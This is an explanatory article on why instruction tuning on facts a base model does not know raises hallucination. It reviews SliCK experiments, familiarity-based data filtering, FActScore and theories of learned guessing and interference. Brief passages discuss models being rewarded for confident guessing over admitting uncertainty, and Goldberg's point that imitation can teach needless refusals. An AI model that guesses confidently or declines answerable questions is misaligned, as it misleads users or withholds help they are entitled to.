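# Reducing hallucinations by selecting instruction-tuning data the model already knows

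## What instruction tuning teaches, and why its data may exceed what the model knows

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce fluent statements that are false. One likely cause, among several, is instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to respond to requests by imitating written answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned, and imitating them may teach it to assert things it has no basis for. One remedy is to estimate what the model already knows and train it only on answers that stay within that knowledge.

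Training begins with pre-training, in which developers use a very large body of text to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) well. The result is a base model. What it can supply from its weights alone, without documents in the prompt, is called parametric knowledge, and a model "knows" a fact if it can supply it in this way. But a base model is awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) explains that when a user types a question, the model may answer it, add more questions, or continue with a remark about how important the question is. All of these follow questions in ordinary text.

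Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), addresses this by continuing the same next-token training on pairs of an instruction and a target response. People write some of the targets, and stronger models write the rest. Alpaca, a dataset common in this literature, has 52,002 examples generated with an OpenAI model. After instruction tuning, many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a person or a program scores them.

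In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) write that a target response carries "two intertwined signals". It shows the model how to answer, including when to reply, how much detail to give and how confident to sound. It also requires the model to produce particular facts. Even writing a haiku requires knowing that the form has three lines and how many syllables go in each. Summarising an attached text takes much less knowledge, because the prompt supplies the facts.

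An accurate target response can contain facts that the model being tuned doesn't know. In an invented example, the instruction asks for a short biography of Marta Hollenbeck, a minor botanical illustrator of the nineteenth century, and a large, strong model writes the target. It correctly states that she was born in Linz in 1841, was apprenticed to an uncle who was a lithographer, made 212 plates for a flora of the Adriatic coast, and died in Trieste in 1903. A developer then uses this biography to tune a much smaller base model, whose pre-training text mentioned Hollenbeck only twice, both times in a list of names. Nothing in the smaller model's weights favours 1841 over 1838 or 1850, but training still raises the probability of "1841" at that point in the sentence. It may also strengthen a general pattern of answering requests about obscure people with an exact year, a town and a count,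 without expressing doubt. That pattern can carry over to other obscure people, to whom the facts about Hollenbeck don't apply.

The target biography has no fault as writing, but it is a problem for a model that does not already know Hollenbeck's dates. It could be harmless for a model that does, so a developer cannot clean a dataset once for every model. The size of the mismatch between a dataset and a model's knowledge depends on the data, the model and the test. When Becker and colleagues probed a small base model, Qwen3-4B, on a set of crowd-written answers, it did not consistently recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge.

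### The conjectures of Schulman and Goldberg

The worry became widely known in 2023 through a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman compared a language model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. For example, a tuning example might ask for the genre of Star Wars and give "Sci-Fi" as the answer. The model already has that fact, so it learns to output what it has. Another might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If "Solo" is missing from the graph, the model learns to answer anyway. The people who write the target answers usually cannot tell whether the model has the fact. Schulman expected that developers who tune a small model on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would have the same problem, and that the small model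 would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, set out the argument at greater length that April. He reasoned that when the model does not know the answer in a training pair, it may memorise the pair, which is harmless but of little use, since the aim is a model that can answer questions outside the training set. Or it may generalise, in which case it learns to make things up. Goldberg added that a model that imitates GPT's answers may also learn the opposite fault, declining questions it could have answered because GPT declined them.

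Goldberg says that his post mostly repeats Schulman's argument, so the two are not independent sources. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, also credit a 2021 post by Leo Gao. Goldberg offered reasoning but no data, and readers soon objected. One argued that the explanation holds only if tuning changes just the last few layers of the network. If tuning changes all the weights, this reader said, the model can store the new fact, much as it does in pre-training, and does not learn to bluff. Gekhman and colleagues later tuned all the weights of a model and still found that errors rose as it learned unknown facts. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where, by that reader's account, supervised tuning gave fewer hallucinations than either the base model or reinforcement learning. Goldberg's argument covers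 only questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, so how much this result weakens it depends on what OpenAI counted.

Goldberg concluded that developers needed reinforcement learning, not that they should filter their data. His reason was that nobody knows what a given model knows. Developers who filter hope to find this out, at least roughly. Schulman's talk gave some support for that hope, since he thought models could often estimate whether they knew the answer to a simple question.

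### Selecting data by familiarity

Familiarity is an estimate, from a model's behaviour or its internal states, of how far it already knows the content of a training example. In outline, a filter built on it works like this:

1. Put each instruction to the base model several times, with some randomness, and collect the answers. A few sample questions and answers in the prompt keep the base model to the right format.
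2. Score the example's familiarity by how well the sampled answers agree with one another and with the target response.
3. Rank all the examples by their scores.
4. Train the base model on the top share and discard the rest.

Ten sampled biographies of Hollenbeck would probably give many different birth years, rarely 1841, so that example would rank at the bottom. Ten explanations of why leaves turn yellow would mostly agree, so that example would rank higher. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a method that follows this outline and adds a score for quality. Its strictest setting keeps 5% of the data, or about 2,600 of Alpaca's examples.

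Discarding 95% of a dataset is less risky if the "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right. It holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and that tuning mainly teaches it a style. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed this in 2023, after about 1,000 carefully chosen examples had been enough to produce a competitive assistant. Gekhman and colleagues think the hypothesis is too simple, because in their experiments the choice of examples also affected how well a model used the knowledge it already had. On either view, it matters a lot which examples are kept. A ranking is only relative, so the top 5% of a dataset full of obscure biographies would still contain unknown facts. Whether a fact counts as "known" also depends on the base model and the test used, and another test may give a different label.

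A harder problem is that the best answers are often the most likely to fail a test of familiarity. Developers want targets from experts, or from the strongest model they can get, because such answers show how to handle a request precisely and completely. But precise, complete answers consist largely of facts, and the facts that only an expert would add tend to be rare in pre-training text. Si and colleagues criticize earlier selection methods for this reason, since choosing examples for quality alone may bring in unfamiliar material. However, a filter for familiarity alone easily passes bland answers on common subjects, and a model that imitates them may become bland itself. A clear account of photosynthesis can be expert work and still contain nothing new to most base models, so quality and familiarity do not always conflict. They conflict most when an answer's value lies in uncommon detail.

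### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for different failures, which Gekhman and colleagues distinguish. A factuality hallucination conflicts with verifiable facts, such as a wrong birth year. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with material in the prompt, such as when a document reports a loss and the model's summary reports a profit. In their own experiments, they use the word more narrowly, to mean a wrong answer from the tuned model to a question that the base model could answer correctly.

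The choice of definition affects what an experiment can show. If the base model never learned Hollenbeck's dates, a wrong year after tuning is a factuality hallucination but not a hallucination in the narrower sense. The narrower sense isolates the damage done by tuning, but it doesn't distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still encodes but fails to output. Faithfulness is a separate matter, because a summary can contradict its source and still be true. Better faithfulness therefore doesn't prove better recall. Used without qualification, "hallucination" means a fluent but false statement.

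### How researchers score factuality and instruction-following

A one-word answer is easy to mark. A biography is not, because true and false statements sit side by side in it, often within one sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Their solution was to split a response into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and to check every claim against a reference source such as Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with a set of atomic claims $A_y$, and a source $C$, the score is

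$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts to which it responds. If a biography makes six claims and the source supports three, it scores 50%. Human annotators gave ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, an average of 58.3% on biographies. Its score fell from 80% to 16% as the people grew more obscure, which is where one would expect a model's knowledge to run thin. Later studies mostly let language models do the splitting and checking, and Min and colleagues reported an error of under 2% for their own automated version.

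FActScore weighs every claim equally, so a wrong nationality lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. It measures only precision, so a model can raise its score by saying less. An unsupported claim is also not always false. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, Min and colleagues attributed a third to causes such as subjective wording, annotators' mistakes or an error in Wikipedia.

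A model's FActScore can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Min and colleagues' original rule leaves them out of the average, while Becker and colleagues' later rule counts each refusal as fully supported. If a model refuses eight prompts out of ten and averages 60% on the other two, its FActScore is 60% under the original rule and 92% under the later one.

A filter that improves factuality might make a model worse at doing what users ask, so instruction-following needs separate tests. MT-Bench has 80 questions on subjects from role-play to coding, and GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten. Each question also has a second turn, which Si and colleagues skip because their training data contain only single exchanges. The grades reflect style as well as substance, and GPT-4 may miss errors. IFEval instead uses prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length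 or a required keyword. Its scoring is objective but narrow, so a biography can get full marks even if every date in it is wrong.

Grading may also encourage hallucination. Most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model that always guesses will therefore outscore a similar model that admits uncertainty, and that developers optimise for these scores. They also argue that errors arise in pre-training, even from text that contains no mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the base model to hallucinate on at least a fifth of them. Choosing better tuning data changes neither the pre-training text nor how benchmarks award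 points, so even a perfect filter would leave both sources of error in place.

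## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it does not know

Schulman and Goldberg did not test their argument with an experiment, but Gekhman and colleagues ran one in 2024. They fine-tuned the same base model many times on datasets of equal size, varying the share of facts the model did not already know, and measured how well each tuned model answered questions about other facts. They first had to determine whether the base model knew the answer to each of more than 80,000 questions.

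### How SliCK sorts questions

They named their test SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. It puts each question to the base model many times, because the answer can change with the prompt and with chance. One question in their data is "What is the capital of Toledo District?", and the right answer is Punta Gorda, a town in Belize. The classification goes like this:

1. Put four other questions about capitals, with their answers, in front of the question.
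2. Collect one greedy answer, for which the model takes the most probable token at every step. Then collect 16 sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting at which the model sometimes takes a less probable token.
3. Repeat this with nine more random sets of four questions, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers.
4. Count an answer as correct only if it matches "Punta Gorda" exactly.
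5. Work out the share of correct answers, separately for the greedy and the sampled ones, and read off the category.

Gekhman and colleagues write this share as $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$, an estimate of how likely model $M$ is to give the correct answer $a$ to question $q$ at temperature $T$, where $T = 0$ means greedy decoding.

| Category | Share correct, greedy | Share correct, sampled | Example |
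|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

For Toledo District, some greedy answers were Punta Gorda and others were Belmopan, the national capital, so the question is MaybeKnown. The first three categories together make up "Known". About a third of the training questions were Unknown.

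Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 of the base model's answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases of the reference answer, or were broader or narrower than it.

The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is more doubtful, because one correct answer in 170 attempts is enough to move a question from Unknown to WeaklyKnown. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included film director and actor, and the sampled answers included musician and journalist. The model may have stored a little information about McGrew, or it may have guessed common occupations until one was right. Only 5% of the questions about which country a place is in were Unknown, against 53% of those about where a person was born. Much of that gap is probably real knowledge, but lucky guesses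 are also more likely for countries because there are far fewer countries than towns.

The Unknown label was mostly accurate. After tuning, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so there were few facts that the models already knew and only needed a better prompt to recall. In a preliminary comparison, the team also tried a test that takes less computation, showing the model the correct answer and asking whether it is true. When both tests labelled the same share of questions as unknown, the tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions labelled by this second test. SliCK was therefore more accurate, but it required 170 answers per question, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

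### The design

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a family of Google models, on questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset in which each question asks for a single fact from the Wikidata database. The questions were closed-book, meaning the prompt contained no document with the answer. The researchers used 12 kinds of question for training and testing, such as where a person was born or what the capital of a region is, and kept 7 other kinds for a separate test.

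Every training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of question types, but the share of Unknown examples ranged from none to all. The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then it answered every training question correctly, which they called convergence. They also recorded results under early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that does best on a separate development set, usually the one reached after 5 to 10 epochs.

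They measured hallucination by accuracy on the test questions. This works because no person, place or answer from the test set appeared in the training set, so a tuned model could only draw on what the base model had known. If one tuned model scored lower than another, it must have failed on questions that the base model could answer. About a third of the test questions were Unknown, so even a model that recalled everything it knew would have scored only about 67%.

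The team chose real facts over invented ones and accepted a small error in the labels. Invented facts would certainly have been new to the model, but they can contradict what it already knows. For example, training a model to say that Barack Obama was born in London contradicts a fact it already has, which is different from teaching it something new.

### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples rose, however long the training lasted. Because the dataset size was fixed, more Unknown examples meant fewer Known ones, and the loss of useful examples could explain the whole drop even if Unknown examples did no harm. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed the Unknown examples from each mixture and trained again on the rest.

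Deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference under early stopping. At convergence, the full mixtures did worse than the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Long training alone was not enough to cause this damage. The full mixtures did get more weight updates over 50 epochs than the smaller filtered datasets, but full-sized datasets of only Known examples also lost very little between early stopping and convergence.

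The difference between the two stopping points arises because the model learned Known examples much faster than Unknown ones. In every mixture, when accuracy on the development set peaked, the model could answer most of the Known training questions but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. After that, accuracy on other questions fell as the model learned the remaining training examples. The pattern also held at learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower.

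To put a number on this, they collected results after every epoch from all the mixtures and fitted a straight-line relationship:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned all of the Known half and none of the Unknown half. If it then learns the Unknown half, the prediction drops by 4.15 points to 36.4%. The measured accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping, when the model was close to the first state, and 38.8% at convergence. The predicted drop is therefore about right, but both predictions are more than two points too low.

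The fit is close, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, meaning that it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but it does not establish a cause. Points from the same training run are not independent, and the number of learned Unknown examples rises as the run goes on, so the fit alone cannot show whether unknown facts or long training lowered accuracy. The comparison with the filtered datasets is better evidence on that question. The two coefficients also describe only one model and one kind of task, so a developer could not use them elsewhere to calculate how many good examples offset a bad one.

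The damage extended to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. On the 7 held-out kinds, the fit gave coefficients of +3.2 for Known examples and −3.0 for Unknown examples, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points on the familiar kinds. Learning where an obscure place is located can therefore make a model worse at saying who founded a company. This part of the result most resembles Schulman's worry about a general habit of unfounded answers, although the smaller effect suggests that some of the damage is limited to questions like those in training. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

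### The most familiar examples are not the best ones

The formula treats all Known examples alike, but they turned out to differ. Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time, again with 6,142 examples, and on a "natural" mixture that kept the original dataset's proportions of each category. The table gives each tuned model's accuracy in per cent.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, convergence | MaybeKnown questions, convergence |
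|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

After fine-tuning to convergence on Unknown examples, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions. Before fine-tuning, it had answered all of them correctly with greedy decoding under each of ten prompts.

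The first two rows matter more for selecting data. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave accuracy about three points higher than training on HighlyKnown examples, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the gain came from MaybeKnown test questions, which the base model could answer only some of the time. Under early stopping, accuracy on these questions was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown examples and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was almost the same either way. A model seems to need practice retrieving facts it holds less firmly, which very easy questions don't provide.

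So a filter that keeps only the most familiar examples may discard some of the most useful ones. A rule that drops Unknown examples and keeps those of intermediate familiarity would fit these results better. The natural mixture was about a third Unknown, yet under early stopping it performed as well as the best single category, so a developer who could have stopped training at the right moment would have gained nothing from filtering here.

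Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar ordering in a separate group of models. They sorted questions about locations into five levels by how often the base model could complete the fact, using 21 sentence templates and 10 samples for each. They then trained for a single epoch on 1,920 examples from one level. LLaMA-3-8B scored 45.5 after training on facts it had never completed correctly, 57.5 on facts it had completed between a quarter and half of the time, and 53.9 on those it knew best. For the 70-billion-parameter version the scores were 40.8, 54.9 and 51.8. (These scores give equal weight to easy and hard test questions, so they are not comparable with Gekhman and colleagues' percentages.)

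But Ye and colleagues also found that 240 examples were enough for the best result at every level of familiarity, including the highest, and that more data often made the model worse. So unknown facts can't be the only reason for the decline in their experiments, although they did make it steeper.

### A replication on newer models

The 2024 study tested only PaLM 2-S, partly because of the cost. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the central experiment on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Gekhman was also first author of the 2024 study, so this is not a fully independent check, but the models come from other companies and the design is cleaner in one respect.

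Kaplan and colleagues used a version of SliCK with 20 runs per question and three sample questions in each prompt, and dropped the two middle categories. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown examples, and tested on other HighlyKnown questions. This test fits the narrow definition of hallucination because the base model could answer every test question. As a control, they trained on the HighlyKnown examples alone.

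In the smallest model, accuracy on the held-out questions peaked at 93% within the first one or two epochs, while the model was learning the format of the task. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. In the control run, accuracy stayed at about 95%. The two larger models ended at 85 to 86% with the Unknown facts and 95 to 97% without them, so a model five times the size lost somewhat less accuracy, but still a substantial amount.

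Fine-tuning did more damage to facts that the base model knew less firmly. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions, which were not in the training data, fell by about 21 points in the smallest model and 18 to 19 points in the larger ones. A study that tests only the facts a model knows best will therefore understate the damage.

In the control run, which used HighlyKnown examples alone, the smallest model answered only 4 to 5% of the WeaklyKnown questions correctly, compared with about 14% for the model trained on the mixture with Unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts may make weakly known ones harder to retrieve. The loss is small in absolute terms because few answers were correct in either case. It is still consistent with the MaybeKnown result from 2024, in that both show that the safest training data for well-known facts can work poorly for other facts.

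Both studies mainly updated all the model's weights. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, LoRA reduced the drop in held-out accuracy but did not prevent it. Accuracy ended at 81 to 83%, compared with 78% for ordinary tuning. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts. As the number of facts rose, the model did worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In almost all runs, more facts moved to a worse knowledge category than to a better one.

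Pletenev and colleagues report that mixing HighlyKnown examples with the new facts gave the best balance of gains and losses, but scores on outside benchmarks still fell. They started with a model that had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to the first round of tuning a base model.

### Early stopping as a remedy

If the damage comes late in training, the easiest remedy is early stopping. The developer tests the model on held-out factual questions during training and keeps the version that answers the most correctly. This doesn't require labeling the training data or generating 170 answers per question. In the original experiment, early stopping removed nearly all the harm that the Unknown examples did.

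It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary instruction tuning. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a dataset with many different tasks may have no single best stopping point. By the time a model has learned to write code or follow a complicated format, it may already have learned some unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues found a hint of this conflict when they tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca for five epochs. After each epoch, they tested it on 229 facts that the base model knew well. The model answered 82.1% of these correctly before tuning, 86.9% after the third epoch, 80.3% after the fourth and 79.5% after the fifth. But its score on a separate test of instruction following was highest after the fourth epoch. A developer who used that test to decide when to stop would have stopped one epoch after factual accuracy peaked and lost more than six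 points.

The fall from peak to finish is small, about 17 questions. Kaplan and colleagues also didn't train a control model on only the known part of Alpaca, so their results don't establish that unknown facts caused the fall. They found that two changes to the training, self-distillation and freezing some of the weights, largely prevented it.

The number of epochs is a poor guide to when to stop, because an epoch can contain very different numbers of weight updates. Ye and colleagues updated the weights after every 8 examples, and Gekhman and colleagues after every 128. After one epoch (240 updates) on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, Ye and colleagues' LLaMA-3-8B already scored almost 9% lower than after training on 240 such facts. Gekhman and colleagues' model was still doing well after 5 to 10 epochs, but that was only roughly 240 to 480 updates. A three-epoch limit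 would allow different numbers of updates in the two set-ups, so a developer has to track the model's score on held-out questions instead.

### What short answers leave open

Exact-match accuracy can fall after fine-tuning even when the model still knows the answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about medicine, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a general quiz, dropped from 65% to 44%. They examined 300 questions that the base model had got right and the tuned model had got wrong. In 77.3% of these, the tuned model was marked wrong because its answer was too wordy or in the wrong format. Putting four sample questions and answers in the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

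This objection is weaker against the EntityQuestions experiments, which use the same format for training and test questions and include a model tuned only on known facts for comparison. A change of format should affect both models equally. Even so, a wrong answer in these experiments does not prove that the fact is gone from the model's weights.

The larger difficulty is that SliCK gives each example one label, which works for EntityQuestions because each example contains one fact, but an instruction-tuning response can contain many. For the invented biography of Marta Hollenbeck, a base model might know that lithographers make plates and that Trieste is on the Adriatic, but know nothing about Hollenbeck's birth, training or death. SliCK does not define whether such a biography is Unknown or MaybeKnown. Exact matching also cannot detect when two biographies state the same facts in different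 words. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave adapting the test to long answers for later work.

Filtering also removes less of value from a quiz than from instruction data. Deleting an Unknown question about where someone was born removes only a fact that the model would have learned slowly, and with some loss of accuracy on other facts. A long answer with a few unfamiliar facts may also show how to organise an explanation or when to qualify a claim, and deleting it removes those lessons too, a loss the experiments did not measure.

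The quizzes also gave the models little choice in how to respond. In the main experiments, every training example had a definite answer, and any wrong answer counted against the tuned model. A person writing a biography can omit a date or say that it is uncertain, and a model could learn to do the same. A model that loses 15 points on a quiz might write essays with more false statements, or shorter and vaguer essays, and quiz accuracy cannot distinguish between the two.

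These questions were still open when Meta tuned its Llama 3 models. Gekhman and colleagues say Meta applied their findings by aligning the training examples with what the models had learned in pre-training. In 2026, Becker and colleagues tested the effect on long answers more directly by varying only the share of known claims in the instruction data.

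## Explanations of why unfamiliar training facts lead to hallucination

Gekhman and colleagues showed that a model loses accuracy as it learns unknown facts, but their experiments did not establish why. Training on such facts may teach the model to guess. New facts may also displace old ones because the model has limited capacity, or they may disturb only those stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. The model may instead learn to answer from the form of a question and ignore whom or what it is about. These explanations differ on which questions a tuned model will get wrong, and therefore on which training examples a filter should remove.

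### Learned guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned Schulman's worry into a hypothesis they could test. During tuning, a model adjusts its weights to lower its loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability. On a familiar question it can do this by using what it already knows. On an unfamiliar question it can't, but it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

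$$G = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(P, t_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $t_i$ is the target answer in example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of an answer distribution $P$ on that example. The blind guess $G$ is a single distribution that ignores the question. In instruction tuning, the distribution with the lowest loss matches the frequency of each target answer among the unfamiliar examples. If a fifth of the unfamiliar biographies in a dataset give a birth year in the 1840s, the blind guess puts a fifth of its probability on the 1840s. The hypothesis predicts that a tuned model's answers will move towards this distribution as test questions become less familiar.

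To test it, they tuned Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. Half the training questions were familiar and half were not, and a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the target letters were spread evenly over all four options. In a second, this was true only for familiar questions, and the target letters for unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over the four letters. The second model's approached an even split between B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

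A second experiment used TriviaQA, where a question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, instead refused more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" targets placed at random, refused about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Since the second and third models were trained on the same number of refusals, the difference between them must come from which questions had "I don't know" as the target.

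Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Kang and colleagues scored a correct answer +2, a wrong answer −3, and a refusal either −3 or 0. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when a refusal scored −3 and refused when it scored 0. Goldberg's preferred remedy, reinforcement learning, therefore works only if refusing earns a higher reward than guessing does on average.

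This is strong evidence of what a tuned model does when it lacks the answer, because the compared models differed only in how the researchers supervised the training examples. It is much weaker evidence of why a model would start to fail on questions it used to answer correctly. Kang and colleagues also limit their explanation to wholly unfamiliar questions and leave open what happens with partly familiar ones.

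### Displacement or interference

A model has a fixed number of weights, so new facts might push out old ones. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, found that a model learns facts slowly during tuning and needs significant capacity to learn them. This makes displacement plausible but doesn't show that old facts are lost. Displacement should damage all kinds of stored facts, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts instead interfere with similar stored facts, the damage should depend on how closely the two resemble each other.

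Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions against each other by training Qwen 2.5-1.5B on invented places and the countries they are in. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording, the choice of countries and the training procedure were the same for both, and the number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every case.

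After training on a million facts about places with name-like identifiers, the model's accuracy on questions the base model could already answer was 39 points below its peak. When the places had random identifiers instead, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale. Changing the countries to invented names or random labels made almost no difference, so the damage came from how the places were named. Displacement can't easily explain this, since the same model had room for a million facts when the places' identifiers resembled nothing it knew. But a fact that pairs a place with its country contains little information, and a much larger body of new material might still exceed a model's capacity.

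The team then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of each kind and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. They then tuned the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

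| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities in the last layer | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The model forgot more when the new names more closely resembled those of real cities. Its representations of known places also changed during training. By the end of the first epoch, as the model learned the task, they had shifted by about 5%, whether the new places had random identifiers or names like those of real cities. The shift then stayed at about 5% with random identifiers but grew to about 11% with the realistic names.

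### A memory model of interference

To explain why resemblance matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the network's store of facts as a single matrix. The network turns each subject $x$, such as Milan, into a vector $k_x$, its key. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output direction $u_y$. The memory $W$ adds up all the stored pairs:

$$W = \sum_{x} u_{a(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

Here $a(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about $x$, the network multiplies $W$ by the key $k_x$ and gives each answer $y$ the score $u_y \cdot (W k_x)$, where $u_y$ is the output direction for $y$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Keys in a real network overlap, so a question about Milan retrieves what the memory holds for Milan plus some of what it holds for similar subjects. It would retrieve only what is stored for Milan if all the keys were at right angles to each other.

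One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the memory by

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\, k_{x_j}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The step therefore strengthens the new answer and weakens whatever the model would have said. For a subject $x_h$ that is not in the training data, the score of answer $y$ changes by

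$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The last factor, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Milan because their keys overlap a lot. Learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee, whose key overlaps little with Milan's, changes the memory just as much but hardly affects Milan.

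Over $M$ new facts the squared overlaps add up to $S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2$. The model becomes more likely to forget the answer for $x_h$ as the following ratio gets smaller:

$$\frac{m_h \sqrt{d}}{\eta \sqrt{S_h}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, and $m_h$ is the margin by which the correct answer outscored the next-best answer before tuning. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and with their overlap, and facts with a small margin should be forgotten first. This fits the larger losses on MaybeKnown questions.

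The model explains the order of the rows in the table, but it does less well when scale and similarity vary together. If the similarities in the table stand in for the overlaps, $S_h$ is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should then have caused more forgetting, but forgetting was about 4 points with the identifiers and about 10 with the name-like places. Either the overlap that matters is far smaller for random identifiers than the last-layer similarities indicate, or the formula leaves something out. The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed during tuning, although Kaplan and colleagues' measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues present the model as qualitative, and their experiments are better evidence for interference than the equations.

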